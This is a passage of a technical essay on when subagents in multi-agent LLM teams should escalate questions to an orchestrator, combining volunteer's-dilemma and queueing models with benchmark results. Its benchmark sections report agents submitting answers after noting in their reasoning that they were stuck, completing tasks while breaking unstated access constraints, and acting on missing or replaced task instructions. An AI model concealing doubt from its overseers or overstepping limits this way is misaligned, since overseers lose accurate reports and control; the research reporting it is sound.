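A set of rules is "person-by-person satisfactory" if no agent can improve the team's result by changing only its own rule. The best set of rules always has this property, but a much worse set can have it too.

Suppose all three copies in the billing job have noticed the dinar prices and realized that the brief is wrong. The team loses 100 if they all keep using cents and nothing if they all switch to thousandths. If only some switch, customers receive wildly wrong bills and the team loses 150. A copy that expects its siblings to obey should obey too, because switching alone would raise the loss from 100 to 150. If all three expect this, each makes the best reply to the others, but the team loses 100 that it could have avoided if they had all switched.

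A message to the orchestrator, at a cost of 8, gets the team out of this position because the orchestrator can change all three briefs at once. In Varaiya's terms, the message changes the information structure $\eta$.

Identical rules also cause problems when the team needs its members to do different things. *Optimal Symmetric Strategies in Multi-Agent Systems with Decentralized Information* (Sudhakara and Nayyar, 2023) gives an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team loses 1 if they choose the same number. If both follow the same deterministic rule, they always choose the same number and the team loses 1. If each tosses a coin, the expected loss is 0.5. With separate instructions, one could choose 0 and the other 1, and the team would lose nothing. Randomizing helps here only because the agents have to share a rule, as they might if neither knew whether it was agent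 1 or agent 2.

### Ten copies see the same fault

Suppose ten copies all notice the same fault in a shared file. Each report lowers the team's payoff by 1. If nobody reports the fault, the payoff falls by 100, but one report is enough to prevent that loss.

A copy that ignores its siblings will report the fault, because the team loses 1 if it reports and 100 if nobody does. If all ten copies do this, the team loses 10, 9 of it unnecessarily, since one report is enough. If each copy instead stays silent because it expects a sibling to report the fault, the team loses 100.

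Now let each copy report with probability $q$, independently of the others. The expected cost is

$$C(q) = 10q + 100(1-q)^{10}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$10 - 1000(1-q)^9 = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad (1-q)^9 = 0.01 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 0.40.$$

At that probability, the team sends four reports on average and stays completely silent 0.6 percent of the time, so the expected loss is $4.0 + 0.6 = 4.6$. The condition reflects that a report makes a difference only if the other nine copies are silent, which happens with probability $(1-q)^9$. The report then prevents a loss of 100, so it is worth the loss of 1 from sending it when that probability is at least 1 percent.

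If the brief names one copy as the reporter, the cost is 1.

This is a version of a game that Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, used to study how groups fail to provide something that any one member could provide for all. He connected the failure with "diffusion of responsibility", which researchers have since looked for in teams of language-model agents. Archetti (2009), in *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group*, applies the game to animals that spot a predator. Calling the alarm costs the caller $c$, and each animal loses $a$ if nobody calls. In equilibrium, each of $N$ animals stays silent with probability

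$$\gamma = \left(\frac{c}{a}\right)^{1/(N-1)}.$$

If ten selfish animals each lose 10 when nobody calls, each stays silent with probability 0.77. Their total expected cost is 10, the same as if they all called every time. For copies that care about the team's whole loss, the total falls to 4.6. Archetti's formula for related animals replaces $a$, each animal's loss when nobody calls, with $a[1 + r(N-1)]$, where $r$ is their relatedness. For clones, $r = 1$, which gives the same 0.40 chance of calling as the calculation for the ten copies.

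But a shared goal doesn't remove the problem, which gets worse in larger teams. The table holds the loss from a report at 1 and the team's loss from silence at 100.

| Copies that see the fault | Best common chance of reporting | Chance that nobody reports | Expected cost | Cost if all report | Cost with one named reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.01% | 1.99 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.60% | 4.60 | 10 | 1 |
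| 100 | 0.05 | 0.95% | 5.50 | 100 | 1 |

If one of the ten copies switched to always reporting, or to never reporting, while the others kept following the common rule, the expected loss would still be 4.6. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) prove in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* that when interchangeable team members share one payoff, no single member can improve on the best common rule. If that rule is random, several members changing together often can. Here, having one copy always report while the other nine stay silent would reduce the expected loss from 4.6 to 1, but a developer who tested changes to one subagent's instructions at a time would find no improvement.

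Emmons and colleagues generated games with random payoffs and found that the best common rule they could find involved choosing actions at random in 36 to 60 percent of them, depending on the number of players and actions. In other games, a fixed rule is best. In one of their examples, ten robots earn 1 if all of them choose action A, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses B and the rest choose C. Without assigned roles, trying for the larger reward is a mistake, because even if each robot chooses B with the ideal probability of 0.1, exactly one does so only 39 percent of the time.

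In some teams, a common rule works as well as letting members follow different rules. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) shows this for convex problems with interchangeable observations, where averaging the members' different rules gives a common rule that is at least as good. Averaging doesn't work for fault reporting, because having two agents each report a fault with probability one half is worse than having one agent certain to report it.

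Naming a reporter works only if that copy notices the fault. If it misses 5 percent of faults, the expected cost rises from 1 to 5.95, which is worse than the random rule. (Copies that miss faults independently can keep the random rule's cost at 4.6 by reporting slightly more often when they notice one.) Naming two reporters reduces the cost to 2.15 if they miss faults independently. But copies of one model may well miss the same faults. If they always do, the second reporter adds to the cost and catches nothing extra, so a different model or an automatic check would be a better second reporter.

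If the subagents can see one another's reports, they can also take turns. Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, studies players who decide how long to wait, hoping somebody else will volunteer. The brief could set those waits in advance, so that the first copy reports at once, the second reports after a minute if no report has appeared, and so on. The team then usually sends one report, and if the first copy misses the problem, there is only a short delay. Without a shared list of reports, the brief has to assign reporting by name or by subject, for example by making the price-list copy responsible for anything about currencies.

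### A queue for the orchestrator's attention

Even if every surprise is different, the subagents share one orchestrator. Suppose 20 subagents each meet 6 surprises an hour, and the orchestrator can answer 60 questions an hour. The team meets 120 surprises an hour, so the orchestrator can deal with at most half of them.

The simplest queue model assumes that questions arrive at random and independently of one another, that answering times vary randomly around an average of one minute (with an exponential distribution), and that the orchestrator answers questions in order. It also assumes that nobody withdraws a question and that subagents go on meeting surprises at the same rate while they wait. If $\lambda$ questions arrive per hour and the orchestrator can answer $\mu$, the mean time from question to answer is

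$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}.$$

If the subagents escalate a third of their surprises, 40 questions arrive per hour and the mean delay is $1/20$ of an hour, or 3 minutes. If they escalate 45 percent, the mean delay is 10 minutes. If they escalate half, the queue grows without limit. Copies of one model will tend to share any bias towards caution, so a shift of five percentage points in every copy could turn a 10-minute mean delay into one that keeps growing.

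The delay to the subagent that asks is only part of the cost. The average number of unanswered questions is $\lambda/(\mu-\lambda)$, so one more question adds

$$\frac{\mu}{(\mu-\lambda)^2}$$

hours of waiting across the team. When the subagents escalate a third of their surprises, that is 9 minutes, of which 3 fall on the asker and 6 on everyone else. At 45 percent, it is 100 minutes, of which 90 fall on others. A subagent that considers only its own wait will therefore ask far too often when the orchestrator is busy, even if it wants what is best for the team.

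If a subagent halts until it gets an answer, it can't meet new surprises, which limits the queue. With the other assumptions unchanged, the results are:

| Share of surprises escalated | Mean delay if subagents keep working | Mean delay if they halt | Subagents idle on average if they halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 3 minutes | 2.3 minutes | 1.4 |
| 45% | 10 minutes | 3.2 minutes | 2.5 |
| Half | no limit | 3.8 minutes | 3.2 |
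| All | no limit | 10 minutes | 10 |

Halting prevents an endless queue by stopping the work. If every subagent escalates every surprise, half the team is idle at any time.

The delay also depends on the other assumptions. If every answer takes exactly one minute, the 10-minute delay falls to 5.5 minutes, because no long answer holds up the rest. But if all twenty copies report the same fault at once and the orchestrator answers them one by one, the average delay is 10.5 minutes even if the queue was empty before.

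**Broadcast answers** help most with shared surprises. Suppose each question comes from two subagents on average, and the orchestrator recognizes the duplicates immediately and sends one answer to both. If the subagents escalate half their surprises, only 30 distinct questions arrive per hour, and the mean delay is 2 minutes instead of growing without limit.

Prioritizing urgent questions changes which questions wait longest. At the 45 percent level, suppose one question in nine is urgent and the orchestrator always takes urgent questions next. Urgent questions then wait 2 minutes on average and the others 11, so the overall average is still 10. This helps if delay does more harm to urgent questions than to others, and if subagents don't mark everything as urgent.

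Batching reduces the orchestrator's work but can delay some questions. Suppose each subagent sends its questions in pairs, and a pair takes 1.5 minutes to answer instead of 2. If subagents escalate half their surprises, the queue becomes manageable, with a delay of about 6 minutes. But a subagent that escalates three surprises an hour holds the first question of each pair for 20 minutes on average. It seems better for the orchestrator to group related questions that are already waiting.

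A real orchestrator may also slow down as its context fills. In *The Orchestrator's Tax* (2026), Garg, a software engineer, describes a coding session with four subagents in which two status checks each copied a subagent's full transcript into the orchestrator's context. Each transcript was tens of thousands of tokens long and stayed in the context for every later turn. This is a single session without exact token counts, but it suggests that long escalations can slow down later answers as well as the current one. A subagent should therefore send the surprise and the decision it needs, without its full transcript.

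Garg also considered making the orchestrator ask for approval before launching any subagents, but rejected the idea because it would have added an exchange to every session and Garg expected to start approving the requests automatically. The problem was a missing fact about how subagents receive instructions, so Garg added it to the standing instructions. Similarly, when several subagents ask the same question, an orchestrator can add the answer to every later brief.

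### How much each level should settle alone

Economists have studied a similar division of work in human organizations. *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (Garicano, 2000) models an organization in which it is hard to match a problem with someone who knows the solution. Production workers therefore learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the rest to specialists. The organization spends less on training because nobody has to know everything, but the specialists spend time helping.

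A simplified calculation shows how the cost of asking affects this division. Suppose the orchestrator can prepare a subagent for more kinds of surprise by writing a longer brief, starting with the most common. Each unit of briefing costs $k$, and after $z$ units, a share $e^{-z}$ of surprises still needs a question. If the subagent meets $m$ surprises and each question costs $c$, the total cost is

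$$kz + mc\,e^{-z},$$

which is lowest when the subagent escalates the share

$$e^{-z} = \frac{k}{mc}.$$

With $k=16$, $m=6$ and $c=8$, the subagent should escalate a third of its surprises. If questions become twice as costly, it should escalate only a sixth, and the orchestrator should write a longer brief. If briefing becomes more costly, the subagent should ask more. (When $k$ is larger than $mc$, the orchestrator shouldn't write the extra guidance at all.)

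The division also limits the size of the team. Suppose each subagent meets 6 surprises an hour and the orchestrator can answer 60 questions an hour. The orchestrator can then support at most 30 subagents if each escalates a third of its surprises, or 60 if each escalates a sixth.

Garicano's specialists are better than the workers at hard problems, but an orchestrator usually only knows more about what the user wants and what the other subagents are doing. So a subagent should try to solve difficult local problems itself, such as an obscure error in the price-conversion code, and escalate problems that affect the rest of the team, even if they look easy.

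### Too many questions or too many clashes

Raising the escalation threshold shortens the queue, so the copies spend less time waiting, but more clashes go unnoticed until the orchestrator combines their work.

To compare the two errors, suppose again that the twenty subagents meet 120 surprises an hour and keep working while they wait for answers. The rework that an unreported surprise causes at integration follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes, so most surprises cause less than that and a few cause much more. Each subagent can correctly estimate how much rework a surprise would cause, and it escalates when the estimate is above a common threshold. An answered question causes no rework at integration, but the subagent has to redo one minute of work for each minute it waits for the answer.

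| Escalate if rework would exceed | Share escalated | Rework at integration per hour of work | Work redone because of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 minutes | 10% | 804 minutes | 15 minutes | 819 minutes |
| 16 minutes | 20% | 574 minutes | 40 minutes | 614 minutes |
| 11 minutes | 33% | 361 minutes | 120 minutes | 481 minutes |
| 9 minutes | 40% | 280 minutes | 240 minutes | 520 minutes |
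| 8 minutes | 45% | 229 minutes | 540 minutes | 769 minutes |

The best threshold is just under 11 minutes. The average wait at that threshold is only about 3 minutes, and the difference accounts for the delay that each question causes for other subagents. If each subagent asked whenever the rework would exceed its own expected wait, the team would settle at a threshold of about 8.2 minutes. The subagents would then escalate 44 percent of surprises and together lose about 670 minutes an hour, 40 percent more than at the best threshold.

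Losses rise much faster when the threshold is too low, which causes too many questions, than when it is too high. Moving the threshold from 11 minutes to 8 adds 288 minutes of loss, while moving it from 11 to 16 adds 133. This assumes that the amount of rework is the same however late the clash appears. In the physics project, later results relied on the mistaken assumption before anyone corrected it, and a delay of that kind would make a high threshold more harmful than it appears in the table.

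An orchestrator can see how many questions are in its queue, which its subagents usually can't. It could set an initial escalation threshold in the brief, then raise it for later subagents if questions pile up, or lower it if it finds unreported conflicts when combining the subagents' work. It can also require subagents to report some surprises regardless of the threshold, such as anything that would delete data, so that it still hears about the most important ones when it is busy.

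## Experiments: do language models ask when they should?

To test whether an agent asks when it should, researchers usually take a task it can already do, remove some of the information it needs, and give it a tool for asking questions. A simulated human answers the questions, so these tests are only indirect evidence about subagents and orchestrators. But a subagent also has to notice that information is missing, recognize that it can't find it alone, and ask a question specific enough to get it.

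### How HiL-Bench measures over-asking and under-asking

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) adapts 300 existing tasks, half of them software changes and half database queries. Annotators put three to five gaps in most tasks, 1,131 in all. In 42 percent of the gaps, information is missing. For example, one query has to count "quick pit stops", but nothing defines "quick". Another 36 percent are ambiguous, such as a request about "countries in the Middle East". The remaining 22 percent are contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that names schools in the south.

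Most gaps appear during the work, as the dinar prices did in the billing job. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read a database task but couldn't inspect the database, it resolved 11 percent of the gaps, versus 61 percent with full access. An orchestrator that invites questions only at the start would therefore miss most of the gaps.

The annotators had to make each gap realistic, and serious enough to prevent a correct result. Each gap also needed one exact answer that the agent could neither guess nor find in its materials. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if reference models passed it at most 5 percent of the time without asking and at least one model passed it close to 90 percent of the time when given all the answers.

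The agent asks questions through a tool, which uses another language model to compare each question with a list of the gaps. If the question targets a gap, the tool returns the answer. Otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question". A very broad question gets no answer, and a question that covers several gaps gets an answer for only one of them.

The score combines precision $P$, the share of questions that target a gap, with recall $R$, the share of gaps that the agent resolves:

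$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Low recall means an agent asks too little, and low precision means it asks too much. An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80 percent recall but only 8 percent precision, so it scores 14.5 percent.

### Results for models from early 2026

A model passes a task if at least one of three attempts is correct.

| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to decide whether to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
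|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Software tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
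| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The large fall in passed tasks somewhat exaggerates how badly the models ask, because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. If Claude Opus 4.6 had an independent 61 percent chance of resolving each of four gaps in a database task, it would resolve all four in only 14 percent of attempts. Given three attempts, it would have a 36 percent chance of doing so at least once, close to its actual score of 39.3 percent. A subagent that raised 61 percent of its surprises would be useful in many jobs, but not where one missed surprise ruins the result.

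All four models did worse on software tasks than on database tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the models have learned so much about normal engineering practice that they fill gaps in software tasks with plausible defaults. A database query more often depends on a company's own definitions, so a missing one is easier to notice.

Ask-F1 weights precision and recall equally on every task, but according to the theory, the right balance depends on the stakes. We can adjust for this using the average number of questions per task. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.5 questions and GPT-5.4 asked 1.7. Claude's 2.8 extra questions resolved about 1.5 more gaps, so they were worth asking if a missed gap does at least twice as much harm as a question. On software tasks, Claude asked 4.7 questions and GPT-5.4 asked 1.8, but Claude's extra questions resolved only about 0.27 more gaps. They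 were worth asking only if a missed gap does at least about 11 times as much harm as a question.

### Noticing the problem and submitting anyway

Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failed runs. They found a different pattern in each family of models.

The GPT models usually acted confidently on a wrong belief. According to the documentation for one database task, the production database had no column called "economic_resilience". GPT-5.4 interpreted the phrase "stable economic conditions" as referring to that column and used it anyway. Being able to ask made little difference to how these models failed, because they rarely recognized that they needed to ask.

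Gemini 3.1 Pro asked more on database tasks, averaging 6.6 questions, but many were too broad or off target. Without the tool, it often explored a database but never ran the final query. This failure accounted for 28 of its classified tool-use errors, and wrong calls accounted for 19. With the tool, those numbers fell to 3 and 14. Getting an answer seems to have helped it stop exploring and run a final query, though the query was often still wrong.

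Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway. This accounted for 9 of its 20 database failures in the category that covers pursuing the wrong goal and inventing information. Claude had no tool for asking questions in those runs, but when it had one, the figure was still 8 of 20. The samples are small, but the pattern matters for delegation because it shows that a model can notice a problem and not act on it. An orchestrator that receives only the final report would not see the doubt. The brief could ask for it, for example by requiring each subagent to list any point at which it thought the task might be impossible.

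### Models released since mid-2026

Newer models do much better. In the extended results from Trinh and colleagues, GPT-5.5 passed 32 percent of the software tasks, compared with 1 percent for GPT-5.4, and resolved 55 percent of the gaps. Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard, which covers both kinds of task, showed these scores on December 5, 2026:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
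| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.0% |
| GPT 6 Astra | 65.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 50.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 39.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3% |
| GPT 5.4 | 9.7% |

These scores aren't directly comparable with those in the paper, where Claude Opus 4.6 passed 24 percent of the combined tasks. But on the leaderboard, the best score is now twice that of Claude Opus 4.6. It also falls within the 75 to 89 percent range that early-2026 models reached when given all the information. The newest models would probably do even better with full information, so some gap is likely to remain.

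Under-asking on HiL-Bench therefore looks largely fixable by developers, at least when the system prompt tells the agent that a knowledgeable human is available. Two hundred of the 300 tasks are public, so training on them or on similar tasks could account for some of the improvement. Progress has also been uneven, with Gemini 4 Carbon scoring well below the earlier Gemini 4 Argon.

### What an extra question adds

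HiL-Bench contains only tasks that require questions, whereas *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also includes some that don't. Pu, Lee and colleagues used a language model to remove one or two pieces of information from long tasks, such as the goal, a limit or the location of a file. They then ran agents on each new version to see whether the missing information mattered. Of the 285 versions they kept, agents always failed 121, got varying results on 94, and could reliably infer what was missing in the other 70.

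The table gives results for models from late 2025 on 100 versions of tasks that use a range of online tools. A run is one attempt at a task, and success again means at least one good result in three runs.

| Model | Runs with a question | Average questions per run | Success without asking | Success with asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 0.80 | 47% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 0.81 | 39% | 71% |
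| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 0.67 | 46% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 0.53 | 44% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 1.68 | 42% | 74% |

Pu and colleagues divide each model's improvement by the number of questions it asked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both improved their success rates by 32 percentage points, but GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions, so it gained only 0.07 points per question, compared with 0.17 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A language model that judged the runs found over-asking in 38 percent of the runs where GPT-5.2 asked questions. It more often found under-asking for Gemini 3 Flash, in 31 percent.

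On programming tasks, however, frequent asking helped GPT-5.2, which asked in 81 percent of runs and saw its success rate rise from 69 to 91 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11 percent of runs and its success rate stayed at 79 percent, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. A high gain per question can mean that an agent asked only the easiest and most valuable questions and skipped others that were also worth asking. On simulated office work, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question of any model on any of the three sets, 0.24 points, but it asked in only 18 percent of runs and its success rate rose by 4.8 points.

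Pu and colleagues also told Claude Sonnet 4.5 different things about the user's availability:

| Description of the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in partial progress from asking |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Sitting with the agent, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Very busy, interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |

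When the agent was told nothing about the user, it did almost as well as when it was told the user was available, and it asked 55 fewer questions. Telling it that the user was very busy cut another 62 questions but reduced the gain by 6.6 points. The agent also responded to how much the missing information mattered. It asked 0.99 times per run when the information was essential and the user was waiting, but 0.22 times when it could infer the information and the user was busy. So an orchestrator can shift a subagent's escalation threshold quite a lot with a sentence or two in the brief, without stating a probability.

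Pu and colleagues found that replacing a detail in a brief with a vague phrase such as "the file" sometimes caused agents more trouble than deleting it. The vague phrase often led agents to make a confident wrong assumption, whereas a deletion could make it obvious that something was missing.

### The software around the model

The same model can behave very differently in different harnesses, the programs that assemble a model's context, give it tools and carry out its actions. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from mid-2026 in four harnesses. It used 48 tasks, each with one complete version and six incomplete versions in which either the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. It ran every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

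Agents in the NullClaw harness asked for clarification in 26.6 percent of runs with incomplete instructions. The averages for Codex, NanoBot and OpenClaw were between 8.5 and 10.7 percent. Mostly because of NullClaw, asking rates varied about twice as much between harnesses (standard deviation 7.4 percentage points) as between models (3.9 points).

Nobody answered the agents' questions. To estimate what answers would have achieved, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. If $C$ is 1 when the agent asked and 0 otherwise, $J$ is the run's actual success and $F$ is the average success with complete instructions, the estimate is

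$$J^{\text{clar}} = (1-C)J + CF.$$

This assumes that an answer supplies everything that was missing, so it is probably optimistic.

Success would have risen from 12.5 to 36.6 percent when the goal was missing, but only from 0 to 3.2 percent when a constraint was missing. If the runs with questions were otherwise typical, these gains imply that agents asked in roughly a third of runs without a goal but only about one run in 25 without a constraint. An agent that doesn't know what to produce soon gets stuck, but one that doesn't know about an access rule can break it and still finish the job. Agents without the constraint completed 77.5 percent of tasks, slightly more than with full instructions, and every completed run violated a constraint.

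Not all of this seems like poor judgement, because an agent has little reason to ask about a rule if nothing suggests it exists. So an orchestrator can't count on escalation to catch constraints it left out of the brief.

*HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial coding agents on HiL-Bench tasks. With default settings, GPT-5.5 in Codex passed about 7 percent of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code 3 percent. Both products have their own tools for asking questions, but the agents rarely used them, partly because some harnesses discourage or prevent questions once implementation has begun.

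The researchers then added a separate asking tool and instructions on when and how to use it. When the instructions said that the agent must ask and would fail the task if it didn't, Codex's score rose to 53 percent and its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7. Claude Code asked only 0.9 more questions on average under the same instructions. Its score improved more when the instructions forbade it to treat patterns in the existing code as an answer, but its best score was only 15 percent. An escalation rule that works well for one kind of subagent may therefore do little for another, and an orchestrator that mixes models or harnesses may need different rules for each.

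Such forceful instructions suit tasks whose answers aren't in the code. In ordinary work, an agent forbidden to infer anything from existing code would ask many questions it could have answered by reading that code.

### Carrying on without any instructions

In a more extreme test, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026, *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*) interrupted agents partway through a task, replaced the task description with "xxxx", and left the record of earlier actions in place. They explicitly allowed the agents to ask for clarification. The agents worked in a text-based household (ALFWorld), a simulated science lab (ScienceWorld) or an online shop (WebShop). The table shows how often the agents asked about the task.

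| Model | Household | Science lab | Online shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 18.7% | 63.3% | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 22.5% | 56.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 10.7% | 6.1% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.1% | 6.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.1% | 3.5% | 0.0% |

In nearly all other cases, the agents took another action. They did so far more often when the situation suggested an obvious next step. In the household, GPT-5.6-Sol acted 99.7 percent of the time when there was one, for example when it was holding an object and had just reached a shelf. When it still had to choose between objects or places, it acted only 28.9 percent of the time. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the task was missing and carried on anyway.

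Continuing can be reasonable, since the earlier actions are evidence of the goal. Someone who has picked up a book and walked to a shelf probably means to put the book there. But an agent that has chosen a product's color and size may be about to spend money on the wrong product. In the online shop, GPT-5.6-Sol acted without asking in 94.6 percent of responses.

Liu and colleagues think training may contribute. An agent trained to imitate recorded actions can often predict the next one from the situation alone, without checking it against the task. When they trained seven smaller models this way, the models gradually attended less to the words of the task and more to the latest observation. The models also became more likely to repeat a recorded action after the researchers changed the task to make that action wrong. One model correctly restated that it had to put two cellphones in a safe,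 then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

This could explain how a subagent obeys a bad brief without deciding to. If the price-list copy has already converted hundreds of prices the same way, it might convert a dinar price that way too.

A modified training method reduced the tendency by penalizing a model if the recorded action depends less on the task description than it did at the start of training. For Qwen3-8B, this raised average success on unfamiliar tasks from 42.5 to 47.6 percent. Liu and colleagues did not report whether the model also asked more questions.

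### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, directly on asking. Each question that targeted a gap earned 0.3 points, and each irrelevant or repeated question lost 0.1. At the end, the model also earned the share of the gaps that it had found, up to 1 point. Ignoring that final bonus, a question with probability $p$ of hitting a gap is worth asking when

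$$0.3p - 0.1(1-p) > 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > 0.25.$$

In a task with four gaps, finding one adds another 0.25 to the final bonus, which lowers the threshold to about 0.15. Training with this reward therefore favors a fairly low escalation threshold, which suits tasks where missing a gap causes failure and asking a question does little harm. Developers who want a subagent that asks less often could raise the penalty for irrelevant questions.

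The researchers trained separate versions on 120 database tasks and 120 software tasks, then tested them on 30 other tasks of each kind. Precision, recall and the share of tasks passed all rose, although the reward included nothing for completing the task. Training on either kind of task also improved asking on the other, but by less than training on the same kind.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty that it couldn't resolve. The transfer supports this, and the higher precision shows that the model didn't just ask more questions about everything. But every training task had several gaps, so the model could also have learned to expect them. Testing it on complete instructions would help distinguish the two explanations. Also, with 30 test tasks of each kind, one task changes the pass rate by more than three percentage points.

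Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained CLARITI, a much smaller model with 8 billion parameters that only writes questions. It asks them all before a separate coding agent starts work. They rewarded it for questions that the task description didn't already answer, that were specific to the problem, that the user could plausibly answer, and that concerned information that tends to affect success. To identify that information, they removed different details from 700 software tasks and compared the results. Error messages seemed to matter most, although the differences between categories were statistically uncertain.

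They tested the questions on 250 incomplete software problems:

| Source of questions | Problems solved | Average questions |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Complete description, no questions needed | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI solved three more problems than GPT-5, so their success rates are effectively equal, but CLARITI asked 41 percent fewer questions. Of its questions, 26 percent were about error information, compared with 10 percent of GPT-5's. In one case where GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions, CLARITI asked none.

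When Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed the reward for answerable questions, the success rate fell to 24.4 percent, little better than not asking. They attribute the drop to useless questions cluttering the coding agent's context. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 Nano had a similar share of answerable questions and still solved 29.6 percent. But a subagent should still avoid asking for things its orchestrator can't know.

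Instructions alone greatly increased asking in Codex, but they don't always produce good questions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that models with such instructions either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing. The paper's training method rewards a question by how much the user's reply raises the probability that a separate, fixed model assigns to the correct answer. This reward resembles the value of information, but it doesn't account for what the answer is used for. A second reward or penalty depends on whether the query was ambiguous.

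Over-asking is easier to see when a test includes complete instructions as well as vague ones. The method in *CLEAT* (2026) produced an agent that asked for clarification on 85.6 percent of vague instructions. Across both kinds of instructions, it chose correctly between asking and answering 83.95 percent of the time. Other methods with similar asking rates on vague instructions differed substantially in overall accuracy, because some also asked when nothing was missing.

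### A simulated human compared with an orchestrator

The human in HiL-Bench can fill every gap, but real people are less reliable. Tang and colleagues compared a standard simulated user with 19 human participants in their planning tasks. 43 percent of the time, the participants' replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7 percent for the simulated user. But the agent's first plan was unworkable less often with people (33 percent of cases) than with the simulated user (49 percent).

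An orchestrator could be worse than either, because if it runs on the same model as the subagent, it may fill the gap with the same plausible guess. Fewer questions are worth asking when the answers are less reliable, so a subagent trained with a human who always knows the answer could learn to ask too often. The kind of reply the subagent needs also matters. *DelegationBench* (2026) tests when agents should ask before acting. Of the 227 runs that ended in a question, 120 needed only permission, and approval resolved 97.5 percent of those. The other 107 offered a choice, asked about timing or needed further information, so an orchestrator's "go ahead" might not have settled them.

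In other ways, an orchestrator is easier to question than HiL-Bench's tool, which rejects broad questions and answers only one point at a time. An orchestrator can interpret a clumsy question, reply to several points at once and volunteer related facts. A subagent with poor precision on HiL-Bench might still get useful answers from an orchestrator.

The simulated humans also answer at once and have no other work, so an agent loses nothing by halting, and one agent's questions never delay another's. In LHAW, the busy executive was only a sentence in the prompt, and the simulated user replied as quickly as before. These tests can measure whether an agent recognizes a gap and asks about it clearly, but not whether it copes with a slow reply or an overloaded orchestrator. They also show little about how the value of an answer changes as work proceeds.

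The selection of tasks probably makes the largest difference. Suppose a subagent reports 60 percent of surprises and asks a needless question on 20 percent of tasks without one. If every task contains one surprise, all its questions are useful. If only one task in ten does, 100 tasks produce 6 useful questions and 18 needless ones. The subagent's judgement is the same in both cases, but in the second, three quarters of its questions to the orchestrator are needless.

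## Experiments: how the value of an answer changes during a task

An answer is worth less if it arrives after the agent has built much of its work on a wrong assumption. Gulati and colleagues measured how quickly answers lose value by supplying missing information at set points in a run. Shaikh's optimal-stopping model leaves out this effect because it treats the senior model as equally likely to succeed whenever it takes over.

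### Supplying the answer at set times

The experiment used 84 of LHAW's incomplete tasks. Of these, 36 involve online tools, 30 simulated office work and 18 software repairs. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash attempted all of them, and DeepSeek V3.2 attempted only the tool tasks. The models either had full instructions from the start, never received the missing information, or received it 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the way through. Each model attempted each of its tasks three times under each of these seven conditions, for a total of 6,048 runs.

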